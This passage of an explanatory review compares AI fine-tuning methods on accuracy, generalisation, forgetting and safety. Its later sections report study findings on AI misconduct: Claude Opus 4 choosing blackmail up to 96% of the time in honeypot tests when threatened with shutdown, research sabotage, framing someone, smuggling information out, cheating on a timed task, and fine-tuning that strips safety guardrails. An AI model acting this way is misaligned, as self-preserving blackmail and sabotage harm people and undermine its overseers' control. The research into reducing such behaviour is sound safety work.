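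| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | not run |

SimPO went from worst to best, while SFT fell from second place to last. Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA and fully fine-tuned the smaller ones. LoRA probably didn't cause the reversal, because it made little difference in a separate test at 3 billion parameters.

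Much of the reversal comes from how the models format their answers. The scores above count an answer only if it follows a strict format. At 7 billion parameters, a looser rule for finding the answer lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises SFT's by 3.9, which leaves the two less than a point apart. The strict rule also made the 3-billion-parameter starting model look far worse than the 1.5-billion one. The 3-billion model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the looser one.

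The methods also trained on different data. SFT used the dataset's reference solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers. A strong model may have little to learn from imitating the reference solutions, so SFT's poor result could be due to the data as much as the loss function. Li's original software also ignored the random seed when ordering the supervised and preference data. Li fixed this and repeated runs on the smaller models, but the 7-billion-parameter ranking still comes from a single data order.

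Online RL did best at 1.5 billion parameters, but only in one version. GRPO scored 58.0% when it applied its loss to each token, while a variant that worked on whole answers scored 39.6%. Another variant broke down and scored 5.2%. The gap between the two working versions is twice as large as GRPO's lead over DPO. Li did not run RL on the larger models, so the study can't show whether GRPO would keep that lead there.

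Li also compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, using five runs of each, and found none significantly better. Five runs could easily miss a real gain of one or two points, though, because DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and uses no reference model, averaged 4.1 points more than DPO but still fell short of the strict threshold Li used to account for the many comparisons.

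The choice of method made little difference outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the five methods Li tested on harder mathematics problems scored within 0.54 points of one another, and the trained models' averages on general reasoning tests were within 0.47 points.

### Several qualities at once

A single average score can hide differences that matter for alignment. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) scored models separately for factuality, safety, conciseness, variety and proactivity (offering a helpful alternative when refusing a harmful request). They applied PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO to the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B, using about 9,700 general and 10,800 safety examples. They also had PPO's reward model pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model.

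The gaps were largest on safety. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered in two test sets unlike the training data.

| Training | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| SFT, best of 16 answers | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.4% |

The SFT model was trained without safety data, so its row doesn't show how well SFT would do on safe example answers. The comparison among the other trained models is fairer. DPO, which needs no reward model or sampling during training, did as well as PPO. ORPO, whose loss includes an SFT term, did worst of the four.

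DPO and KTO kept their factual accuracy best on unfamiliar prompts. DPO was also the most proactive, but its answers were long. PPO best balanced brevity with offering alternatives. The evidence on brevity is weaker than the rest because the judgements of Llama-3.1-70B, the model used as the judge, matched those of human annotators 98.4% of the time on harmful requests but only 63.2% of the time on conciseness, where random guessing would match about half the time.

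Xu and colleagues also found that models with similar safety scores can differ in helpfulness. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, Llama-2-7B was safe in 99.9% of cases after iterative DPO and 99.5% after PPO. But when another model scored helpfulness, the PPO version came out 1.69 points above a published comparison model and the iterative DPO version 2.96 points below it. A safety rate alone would not show this difference, because a model can be safe by saying little that is useful.

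Ordinary DPO reached only 55.4% safety when it started from a general SFT model. Further SFT on safe answers from SafeRLHF raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful. Together, these changes to the data and the starting model raised DPO's safety rate by 40 points, leaving it less than 4 points below PPO's.

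### RL and SFT on the same demonstrations

Comparisons of SFT with preference methods usually train each on a different kind of data. In RLSR, Wang and colleagues used the same 100,000 human demonstrations for SFT and for reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model's answers for being close in meaning to the human ones. They tested three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on two datasets. The table shows some of the results on AlpacaEval. Because language-model judges tend to favour long answers, AlpacaEval also provides a win rate corrected for length.

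| Model and data | Training | Corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Tülu data | SFT | 8.3% | 6.7% | 1,508 |
| | RL | 16.4% | 8.1% | 933 |
| Qwen 32B, Tülu data | SFT | 14.1% | 10.9% | 1,350 |
| | RL | 19.1% | 10.3% | 983 |
| Llama 8B, Infinity data | SFT | 14.9% | 15.2% | 3,370 |
| | RL | 11.2% | 9.0% | 1,504 |

RL's lead on the Tülu data depends heavily on the length correction. Without the correction, the lead shrinks from 8.1 points to 1.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model and disappears for the 32-billion-parameter model. The corrected figure is probably the better measure, but it is an estimate, and RL leads for the larger model only on that estimate. On the Infinity data, SFT beat RL for Llama with or without the correction.

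SFT also did much better than RL at following some explicit instructions. On IFEval, which tests this, Llama 8B scored 18.0 before training, 58.4 after SFT on the Tülu data and 20.6 after RL. A reward for similar meaning may barely depend on whether an answer has the required number of words, whereas a demonstration shows the model exactly what to write. SFT followed by RL scored 62.7, better than either alone.

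Wang and colleagues also used different software, batch sizes (1,024 for RL and 256 for SFT), and learning rates (10 to 30 times higher for SFT) for the two methods. These settings could explain some of the differences in results.

### How much depends on tuning

PPO is especially sensitive to its settings. On APPS, a set of programming problems, Xu and colleagues' 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with a batch of 64 cut this to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. Testing only the default settings would have suggested that PPO makes the model much worse. On HH-RLHF, the same three changes raised the reward score only from 0.706 to 0.718.

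Iterative DPO scored 34.2% on the same problems, below SFT. On CodeContest, a harder set, PPO solved 22.4%, SFT 15.2% and iterative DPO 3.2%, while ordinary DPO produced meaningless code and solved none. In the later experiments, online DPO matched GRPO on mathematics, which suggests that this failure isn't inherent in the DPO loss.

DPO's variants show a similar pattern. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried many settings for DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that divides by answer length. They trained Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF and tested it on HH-RLHF prompts. At their best settings, all three methods had nearly the same average reward score, although SimPO's answers were 23% shorter than DPO's. DPO won 47.5% of its comparisons with SimPO when both used their best settings, but only 44.3% when the researchers compared runs at the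 75th percentile. A developer who can try only a few settings would probably do better with SimPO, even though an exhaustive search would show little difference.

Such searches take a lot of compute. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 86,000 GPU hours on one model. To use less, *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) compared eight preference methods on simulated robots, where the true reward was known. Most did poorly when the labels were noisy or the data mixed good and bad behaviour, so a ranking on clean data may not hold on real comparisons.

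Using the same setting for every method doesn't guarantee a fair test either. Li set β to 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, but SimPO's β multiplies a per-token average and usually needs to be larger. Ahrabian and colleagues searched values from 1.0 to 2.5, so SimPO's poor results on Li's smaller models may be due more to the low β than to the method. Developers can get a more useful comparison by giving each method the same number of trial runs, on a model of the size they plan to release, and comparing the typical runs as well as the best ones.

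## Does RL generalise better and forget less than SFT?

Fine-tuning also changes how a model answers prompts outside its training data. If a developer trains a model to be honest about business plans, it may also become more honest about medical symptoms, which is called generalisation. It may also get worse at writing code or refusing dangerous requests, which is called forgetting. With commonly used settings, RL often leads to better generalisation and less forgetting than SFT, but better data and gentler training settings can remove much of the difference.

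### Changing the rules

The best-known evidence on generalisation comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads text and images, with SFT, then trained it further with either SFT or PPO, using equal compute. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into an equation that equals 24. The prompts included the values of the face cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north", then had to give directions such as "left" in the test. The table shows accuracy under the new rules, measured for navigation as the share of correct steps.

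| Task | Before | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL also generalised better to new images. Training on New York routes with RL raised the model's success rate in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while training with SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

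The biggest differences in the table come from SFT destroying an ability the model already had. Before training, the model took the correct step 80.8% of the time when asked for "left" or "right" in the text version of the navigation task. The navigation result therefore reflects forgetting at least as much as generalisation. In the card game, neither method's training data required the model to use the rule in the prompt, because counting a king as 10 was correct in every training game. RL probably kept more of the model's ability to follow the stated rule because it changed the model less.

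The RL model also received written feedback from a checker and could revise its answer. On the text card game, RL with up to ten rounds of checking improved accuracy under the new rules by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points for one round with the same compute. Without any SFT beforehand, the model gave rambling answers that the checker could not score, and every RL run failed. After too much SFT, RL could not restore accuracy under the new rules.

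### When SFT generalises

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that some earlier studies had stopped SFT too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, correct reasoning from a larger model. After one pass over the data, the model had improved a lot at mathematics, but several of its other skills had barely changed or got worse. With more training, most of those skills recovered and rose above their starting level. After eight passes, accuracy had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on the programming test LiveCodeBench and from 44.1% to 63.3% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

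Repetition mattered more than the number of different examples. With the same batch size and number of steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%.

The content of the examples also mattered. Training on lower-quality mathematics solutions cut the programming score to 20.4%, but training on long reasoning about Countdown, an arithmetic game similar to the card game above, raised it to 43.8%. Ren and colleagues think that habits such as backtracking and checking results carry over to other subjects. Weaker models mostly copied the length of the reasoning and gained little.

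The same training made the models less safe. They produced reasoning that justified answering harmful requests, for example that the answer was "for educational purposes". Safety fell much less when the researchers removed the reasoning from the training examples. A developer therefore can't assume that good behaviour will generalise along with reasoning skill. These experiments compare SFT only with the starting model, so they show that SFT can generalise but not that it generalises as well as RL.

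*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared RL and SFT by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and testing it on 12 other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse. But RL had sampled eight answers to each problem, so it had far more text to learn from. Giving SFT as many correct answers as RL had found, about 39,000, closed most of the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match RL's total, closed the rest. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions can contain useful correct steps.

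The best SFT dataset was the same size, with 90% of its answers coming from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. SFT on this mixture generalised better than RL. This shows that SFT can copy what a model learned through RL, but the recipe still needs an RL run to produce most of the data.

Some of the original gap may also come from answer formats. On MMLU-Pro, the model trained only on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%, while the RL-trained model scored 45.7%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The grader probably couldn't find an answer in most of the SFT model's replies.

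*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data and proposes filtering SFT examples to narrow the generalisation gap with RL in models that read images.

SFT on conduct can generalise better when the examples state a reason. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box. The model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer began with a statement that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. A neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes also raised the rate, from 10.3% to 62.5%, and the researchers can't explain why. In a similar test, examples that explained why animal suffering matters made a model show more concern for animals on unfamiliar prompts.

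### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured forgetting by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or tool use and testing it on six unrelated benchmarks. It tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs RL and SFT achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With RL, the model improved at the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, even without a KL penalty. With SFT, it improved only by losing old abilities, and in mathematics even small gains came with large losses.

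They then looked for a measurement that would predict the loss. The best was the KL divergence from the starting model π₀ to the trained model π, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

In a small image-recognition task, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. Measures of parameter change explained at most 58%. In language models, a curve based on the divergence explained 71%. A developer can compute the divergence during training without testing any old abilities.

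The image task also tested whether RL itself reduced forgetting. A network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing was trained to label each even digit with any even number and each odd digit with any odd number, so many sets of labels were correct. SFT on an arbitrary correct set made the network forget more about clothing than RL did, but SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour made it forget less. RL's advantage therefore came from the answers it moved the network towards, which SFT can also teach if someone supplies them.

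Sampling tends to find such answers because the model can only reinforce what it already produces. In the earlier example of a model with two honest phrasings, at 30% and 10%, the closest always-honest policy keeps them in the same ratio, at 75% and 25%. Call this policy q*, and let p = 0.4 be the original probability of an honest reply. For any always-honest policy q,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*) + \log\frac{1}{p}$$

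The last term, about 0.9, is the smallest possible divergence. Even if RL ended up using only the more common phrasing, the divergence would be 1.2. If a human writer's examples all used a phrasing that the model gives 0.1% of the time, imitating them perfectly would raise the divergence to 6.9.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealised policy gradient with pass-or-fail rewards converges to the successful policy closest to the starting one. The proof measures KL in the opposite direction from their best predictor of forgetting, but the proof's direction explained almost as much of the forgetting in the image task (93%). They don't know why moving further from the starting policy on the new task damages old abilities, and they tested only small and medium-sized models.

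Negative updates, which make wrong answers less likely, were not the reason RL forgot less. On the chemistry task, a model trained by policy gradient on only correct answers kept its old abilities about as well as one trained with GRPO. A model trained with SimPO on stored right and wrong answers forgot about as much as one trained with SFT.

### Learning from the model's own answers

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Training Llama-3.1-8B by SFT on a larger model's answers to MMLU, a general-knowledge test, raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks, including two safety tests, by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. On Countdown, SFT raised the score by 25.5 points and lowered the average on other tasks by 36.4, whereas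 GRPO raised the score by 60.4, again with no loss on other tasks.

Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Plain REINFORCE usually learned less than GRPO but also forgot little, so Chen and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to the on-policy data.

Forgetting less than SFT seems to conflict with RL's "mode-seeking" tendency, which might lead it to abandon old behaviour for new. Chen and colleagues studied this using bell curves as policies. When the policy was a single curve, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. When the policy had separate curves for old knowledge and the new task, RL moved only the new-task curve, while SFT also took probability away from the old-knowledge curve. They argue that language models are more like the two-curve policy.

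Another possible explanation is that SFT trains the model to copy the teacher's style. Suppose a teacher always writes "yes" when the answer is yes, but alternates between "no" and "nope" when it is no. A model that copies these habits might, when unsure, give "yes" a probability of 45% and "no" and "nope" 27.5% each. If it always outputs its most likely word, it will answer "yes", even though the two negative answers total 55%. RL rewards every correct wording equally, so it doesn't train the model to copy the teacher's habits.

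*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin et al., 2026) proves that style preferences like these can be enough to make a model forget a task it had mastered when it is trained with SFT, even if every example is correct. Under the same conditions, RL keeps perfect accuracy. The proof uses a linear classifier that starts with no style preferences, and it calculates RL's gradient exactly rather than estimating it from samples. The proof shows that this mechanism is possible, but not how much of the forgetting in language models the mechanism causes.

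Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on correct answers from the starting model. This data should keep the model closest to its original behaviour, but it still forgot a lot, which is hard to explain by distance alone. Generating new answers before each pass largely solved the problem. They also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments. The SFT runs may have trained too hard on a fixed set of samples, moving the model much further than the data required.

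### How much depends on the training settings

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons and added SFT runs with lower learning rates and smaller batches. Each cell shows the change on the new task, then the average change on the other tasks, in points.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
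|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, following instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, following instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Gentler settings removed most of SFT's forgetting, and with the larger model, SFT kept old abilities about as well as GRPO did. GRPO still forgot less with the smaller model, although Joshi and colleagues didn't tune GRPO in the same way. These results don't overturn *RL's Razor*, which had already compared the methods across many settings and still found a gap.

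Joshi and colleagues mainly compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers without RL. The two did about equally well on science and tool use when the researchers chose settings for both learning and retention. On bar-exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also worked well over a wider range of learning rates. On-policy training therefore seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, even where other methods can also avoid it.

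Researchers usually choose the settings that give the best new-task score, which hides forgetting. On the science task, choosing the SFT run this way added only 2.2 points on the new task but lost another 7.1 points on old abilities. Measured forgetting also depends on the type of test. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require written answers, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests.

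Safety can decline while general knowledge looks intact. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with SFT on bar-exam questions, using settings chosen partly for retention, its MMLU score went from 71.8% to 71.6%, but its score on WildGuardTest, which measures how it handles harmful prompts, fell from 77.2% to 65.2%. Developers can catch this with a few tests. On all three tasks studied, using just three tests (MMLU, a mathematics test and WildGuardTest) led to the same choice of settings as using the full set of nine.

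### Making guardrails survive later training

Developers also want safety training to last when a customer fine-tunes the model for another purpose, but using RL doesn't guarantee that. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) trained several models for safety with GRPO and then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics. The models' safety scores fell as their KL divergence from the safety-trained versions grew.

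Their remedy, FRPO, changes the safety training itself. It tries to maximise the lowest average score among all policies within a certain KL divergence of the trained one. This leads to the objective

$$-\lambda\,\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

along with the usual KL penalty to the reference model. When λ is large, this is close to the average score, as in GRPO. When λ is small, the worst answers dominate. Suppose one model gives safe answers that score 1 in 90% of cases and harmful ones that score 0 in the rest, while another always scores 0.85. The first has the higher average, but with λ = 0.2 the objective gives it only 0.45, against 0.85 for the second. Later training can easily amplify harmful answers that a model already gives 10% of the time, but has less to work with if the model almost never gives them.

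After fine-tuning on general instructions or mathematics, FRPO models refused more harmful requests than GRPO models. Both learned the new task about equally well. On grade-school mathematics, for example, the FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2% and the GRPO version 55.5%. FRPO models also stayed safer when the later training was RL for helpfulness, though they were slightly less helpful.

FRPO also helps preserve skills. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained models with GRPO and FRPO to 73% on a mathematics test, then ran SFT on 25,000 coding examples. The GRPO model's mathematics score fell to 42.3%, while the best FRPO model's fell to 64.5%. Their coding scores were almost identical. FRPO models with other settings scored between 44.5% and 63.1% in mathematics, so the benefit depends on choosing λ well. The protection also assumes that later training keeps the model within a limited distance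 of where it started, and someone deliberately removing the guardrails could exceed that limit.

Behaviour that developers teach through SFT can be fragile as well. De la Fuente and Conmy studied versions of Qwen3-32B trained on answers in which Claude applied a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make the model less self-interested. The trained models chose murder or smuggled information out less often in simulated scenarios, but their accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell. Mixing in harmless prompts with Qwen3-32B's own answers restored most of the accuracy and kept the good behaviour. Using another Claude model's answers to the same prompts didn't restore the accuracy.

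Tests on a smaller model suggest that how much capability a model loses depends more on how familiar the reasoning in its training examples is to it than on the ability of whoever wrote that reasoning. The model lost more accuracy on GPQA when GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the reasoning than when it wrote the reasoning itself or a larger Qwen model did. But GPT-4.1's reasoning taught the intended behaviour more strongly than the model's own, so developers may have to trade the strength of the behaviour against capability.

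The order of training mattered too. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained the finished model on harmless examples answered by Qwen3-32B, GPQA accuracy recovered, but the model lost up to 88% of its improvement in behaviour. A version that had first trained on documents about the intended values lost 39%. The answers probably moved the model back towards its original habits, good and bad. These figures come from a single run, and the researchers didn't test RL. Still, a developer who trains a model on harmless examples after alignment should test its behaviour again, even if its capabilities have improved.

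## Which training stage sets a model's values and safety behaviour?

In most of the models studied so far, SFT set the model's opinions and caution, and the preference training or RL that usually follows changed them little. One reason is that the data and rewards in these later stages often hardly distinguish one set of values from another. Preference training or RL could change behaviour much more when researchers gave it a clear signal about values or safety.

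### Following opinions through training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how models' opinions change during training. They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, adapted from prompts written by people in 75 countries. At regular points in training, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. The researchers averaged these probabilities over each topic's questions to measure the model's value on that topic. In a sample of 100 answers, their judgements matched GPT-4o's 92% of the time.

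Researchers started with four pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and ran SFT on one of two datasets. WildChat contains people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote. For the smallest Llama model, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point, but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 15.

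The models picked up the stances in their training data. Among examples that touched on the 11 topics, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals to take a side, which is typical of GPT-3.5. Developers who use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions may also be setting the models' opinions unintentionally.

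Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models with PPO, DPO or SimPO on comparisons from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They describe the further changes in opinion as minimal. Most were small, but in the UltraFeedback runs PPO raised support for climate action by 20 points and SimPO by 27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

### Widening the value gap

In most pairs in both preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ mainly in length, tone or wording. Bhatia and colleagues call the difference in stance the value gap. They measure it as the distance between the two answers' probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition, written here as a vector s:

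$$\text{value gap} = \big\|\, s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,\big\|$$

Two equally neutral answers have a gap of 0. The maximum gap is √2 (about 1.41), between a fully supportive answer and a fully opposed one. When the gap is close to 0, training makes one answer more likely and another with nearly the same stance less likely, so the effects on the model's opinions mostly cancel.

To widen the gap, the researchers had a larger model write a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive answers as preferred in one version of the data and the opposed answers as preferred in the other. The table shows how many percentage points the smallest Llama model moved towards the preferred stance, starting from SFT on WildChat.

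| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |

With a wide gap, DPO changed the model's opinions more than SFT had. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already favours and moves only partway towards others. That fits the immigration results but not the abortion ones. The SFT model opposed abortion at most 10% of the time, yet DPO moved it 90 points towards opposing it.

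PPO barely changed this model, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty. A weaker penalty did allow larger changes, but the penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At their setting of β = 0.05, if one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 485 million. If the reward model separated the two stances at all clearly, PPO must have stopped far short of that policy.

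Exploration may explain part of this, because PPO can only reinforce stances that the model samples, whereas DPO gets them from the dataset. In another set of runs, the starting model opposed abortion at least 17% of the time, and PPO raised its opposition by 35 points and its opposition to progressive economic policies by 54 points. DPO's learning rate was also 20 times higher than PPO's or SimPO's. The experiment shows that preference training can override opinions learned in SFT, but it is therefore weak evidence about which method does so most easily.

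### Gemini with and without the later stages

These models are small, and their training was much simpler than a commercial model's. In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for much larger models in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. They took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, ran only SFT on them, and compared them with the production versions. They used four groups of tests:

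- **Dilemmas.** An AI grader recorded how often the model made the wrong choice in an ethical dilemma, and how often it seemed to know that it was being tested.
- **Refusals.** The researchers measured how often the model answered harmful prompts unsafely and how often it refused harmless prompts that only looked harmful.
- **Cheating.** The model had to speed up a program, as measured by a timing script it could not edit, and a grader recorded how often it cheated.
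- **Ordinary use.** The models answered 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, and graders searched their reasoning and answers for various unwanted behaviours.

The SFT-only and production models behaved similarly throughout. This surprised the researchers, who now plan to work on safety at the SFT stage. They caution that the result may not apply to other companies' models or future versions of Gemini, and that many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms.

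Gemini's later training changed these behaviours little, but this comparison doesn't measure how much RL could change them. An RL stage that mainly rewards correct mathematics and working code offers little reward for handling a dilemma differently. SFT may also pass on behaviour that RL first produced, if an earlier model trained with RL wrote some of its training examples.

### Teaching Claude the reasons

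In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce agentic misalignment, mostly with SFT. Agentic misalignment is when an AI agent does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. Their tests, called honeypots, put the model in fictional situations where it could do this. In one, the model learns that an employee is about to shut it down and finds evidence of the employee's affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

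Safety training for the Claude 4 models was mostly RLHF on chats without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues think this left the models unprepared for agentic work, so they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, which includes science fiction about dangerous AIs. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a research-sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

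The researchers first tried filtered imitation. They generated honeypots much like those in the tests, let the model respond, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not misbehave. They then generated responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be honest and to leave final decisions to humans, and removed those instructions before training. These responses more often explained the ethical reasons for the model's choice. The table shows average misalignment over the three tests for Claude Sonnet 4.

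| SFT data | Size in tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered for good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the filtered examples left two thirds of the misaligned choices, even though every example showed the right choice in a situation very similar to the test. Training on the responses with ethical reasoning removed most of the misaligned choices.

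In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For example, a user who protects a power grid from cyberattacks asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. Claude explains what to consider but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. This dataset worked as well as a honeypot dataset 28 times its size.

The quality of the answers mattered more than the choice of topic. Claude wrote the advice, then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Leaving out a similar step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%.

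The advice data also produced the best result on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. Training on honeypots can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on synthetic honeypots and almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

This is strong evidence for choosing SFT data carefully, but not for preferring SFT to RL. Kutasov and colleagues report that RL on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects. They used SFT for most experiments because it let them try many datasets quickly.

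### What happened when RL followed

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, before any SFT on chats. In one series of experiments, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on a large set of these documents, although the stories were not about blackmail.

To see whether RL would undo such gains, they prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general SFT. The other three first trained on the constitution documents, then each had a different kind of SFT: general, on harmless conduct, or on questions about the model's values. All four then had RL that rewarded harmlessness. The versions that started out better aligned remained better aligned, and the version with only general SFT also improved.

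RL therefore added to the earlier training without erasing the differences that training had made. But the RL rewards favoured the same conduct as the earlier training, so the experiment doesn't show that the gains would survive RL for other goals. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods don't replace good RL, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating.

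Another experiment varied the RL tasks, which were originally mostly chats in which a user made a harmful request. The researchers left the requests unchanged but added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions. The model never needed the tools, and a human user was always present, but mixing in these tasks still made the model improve somewhat faster on the honeypot tests. It may have learned that its safety training also applies when tools are available.

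Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on the original test, which covers a small set of scenarios. A model can pass the old tests and still fail in new situations, so in summer 2026 Anthropic ran new simulations designed to provoke agentic misalignment in models from six developers (Anthropic, 2026).

### Learning the principles before the examples

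A set of examples can fit several different values. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. One was first trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, to a liking for affordable things. The other was trained on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. Both copies then went through identical SFT to express those preferences. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

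Model spec midtraining adds a stage between pretraining and SFT. In this stage, the model trains on documents that discuss its specification, the developer's written account of how it should behave. The training is ordinary next-token prediction, but on explanations of good conduct instead of demonstrations.

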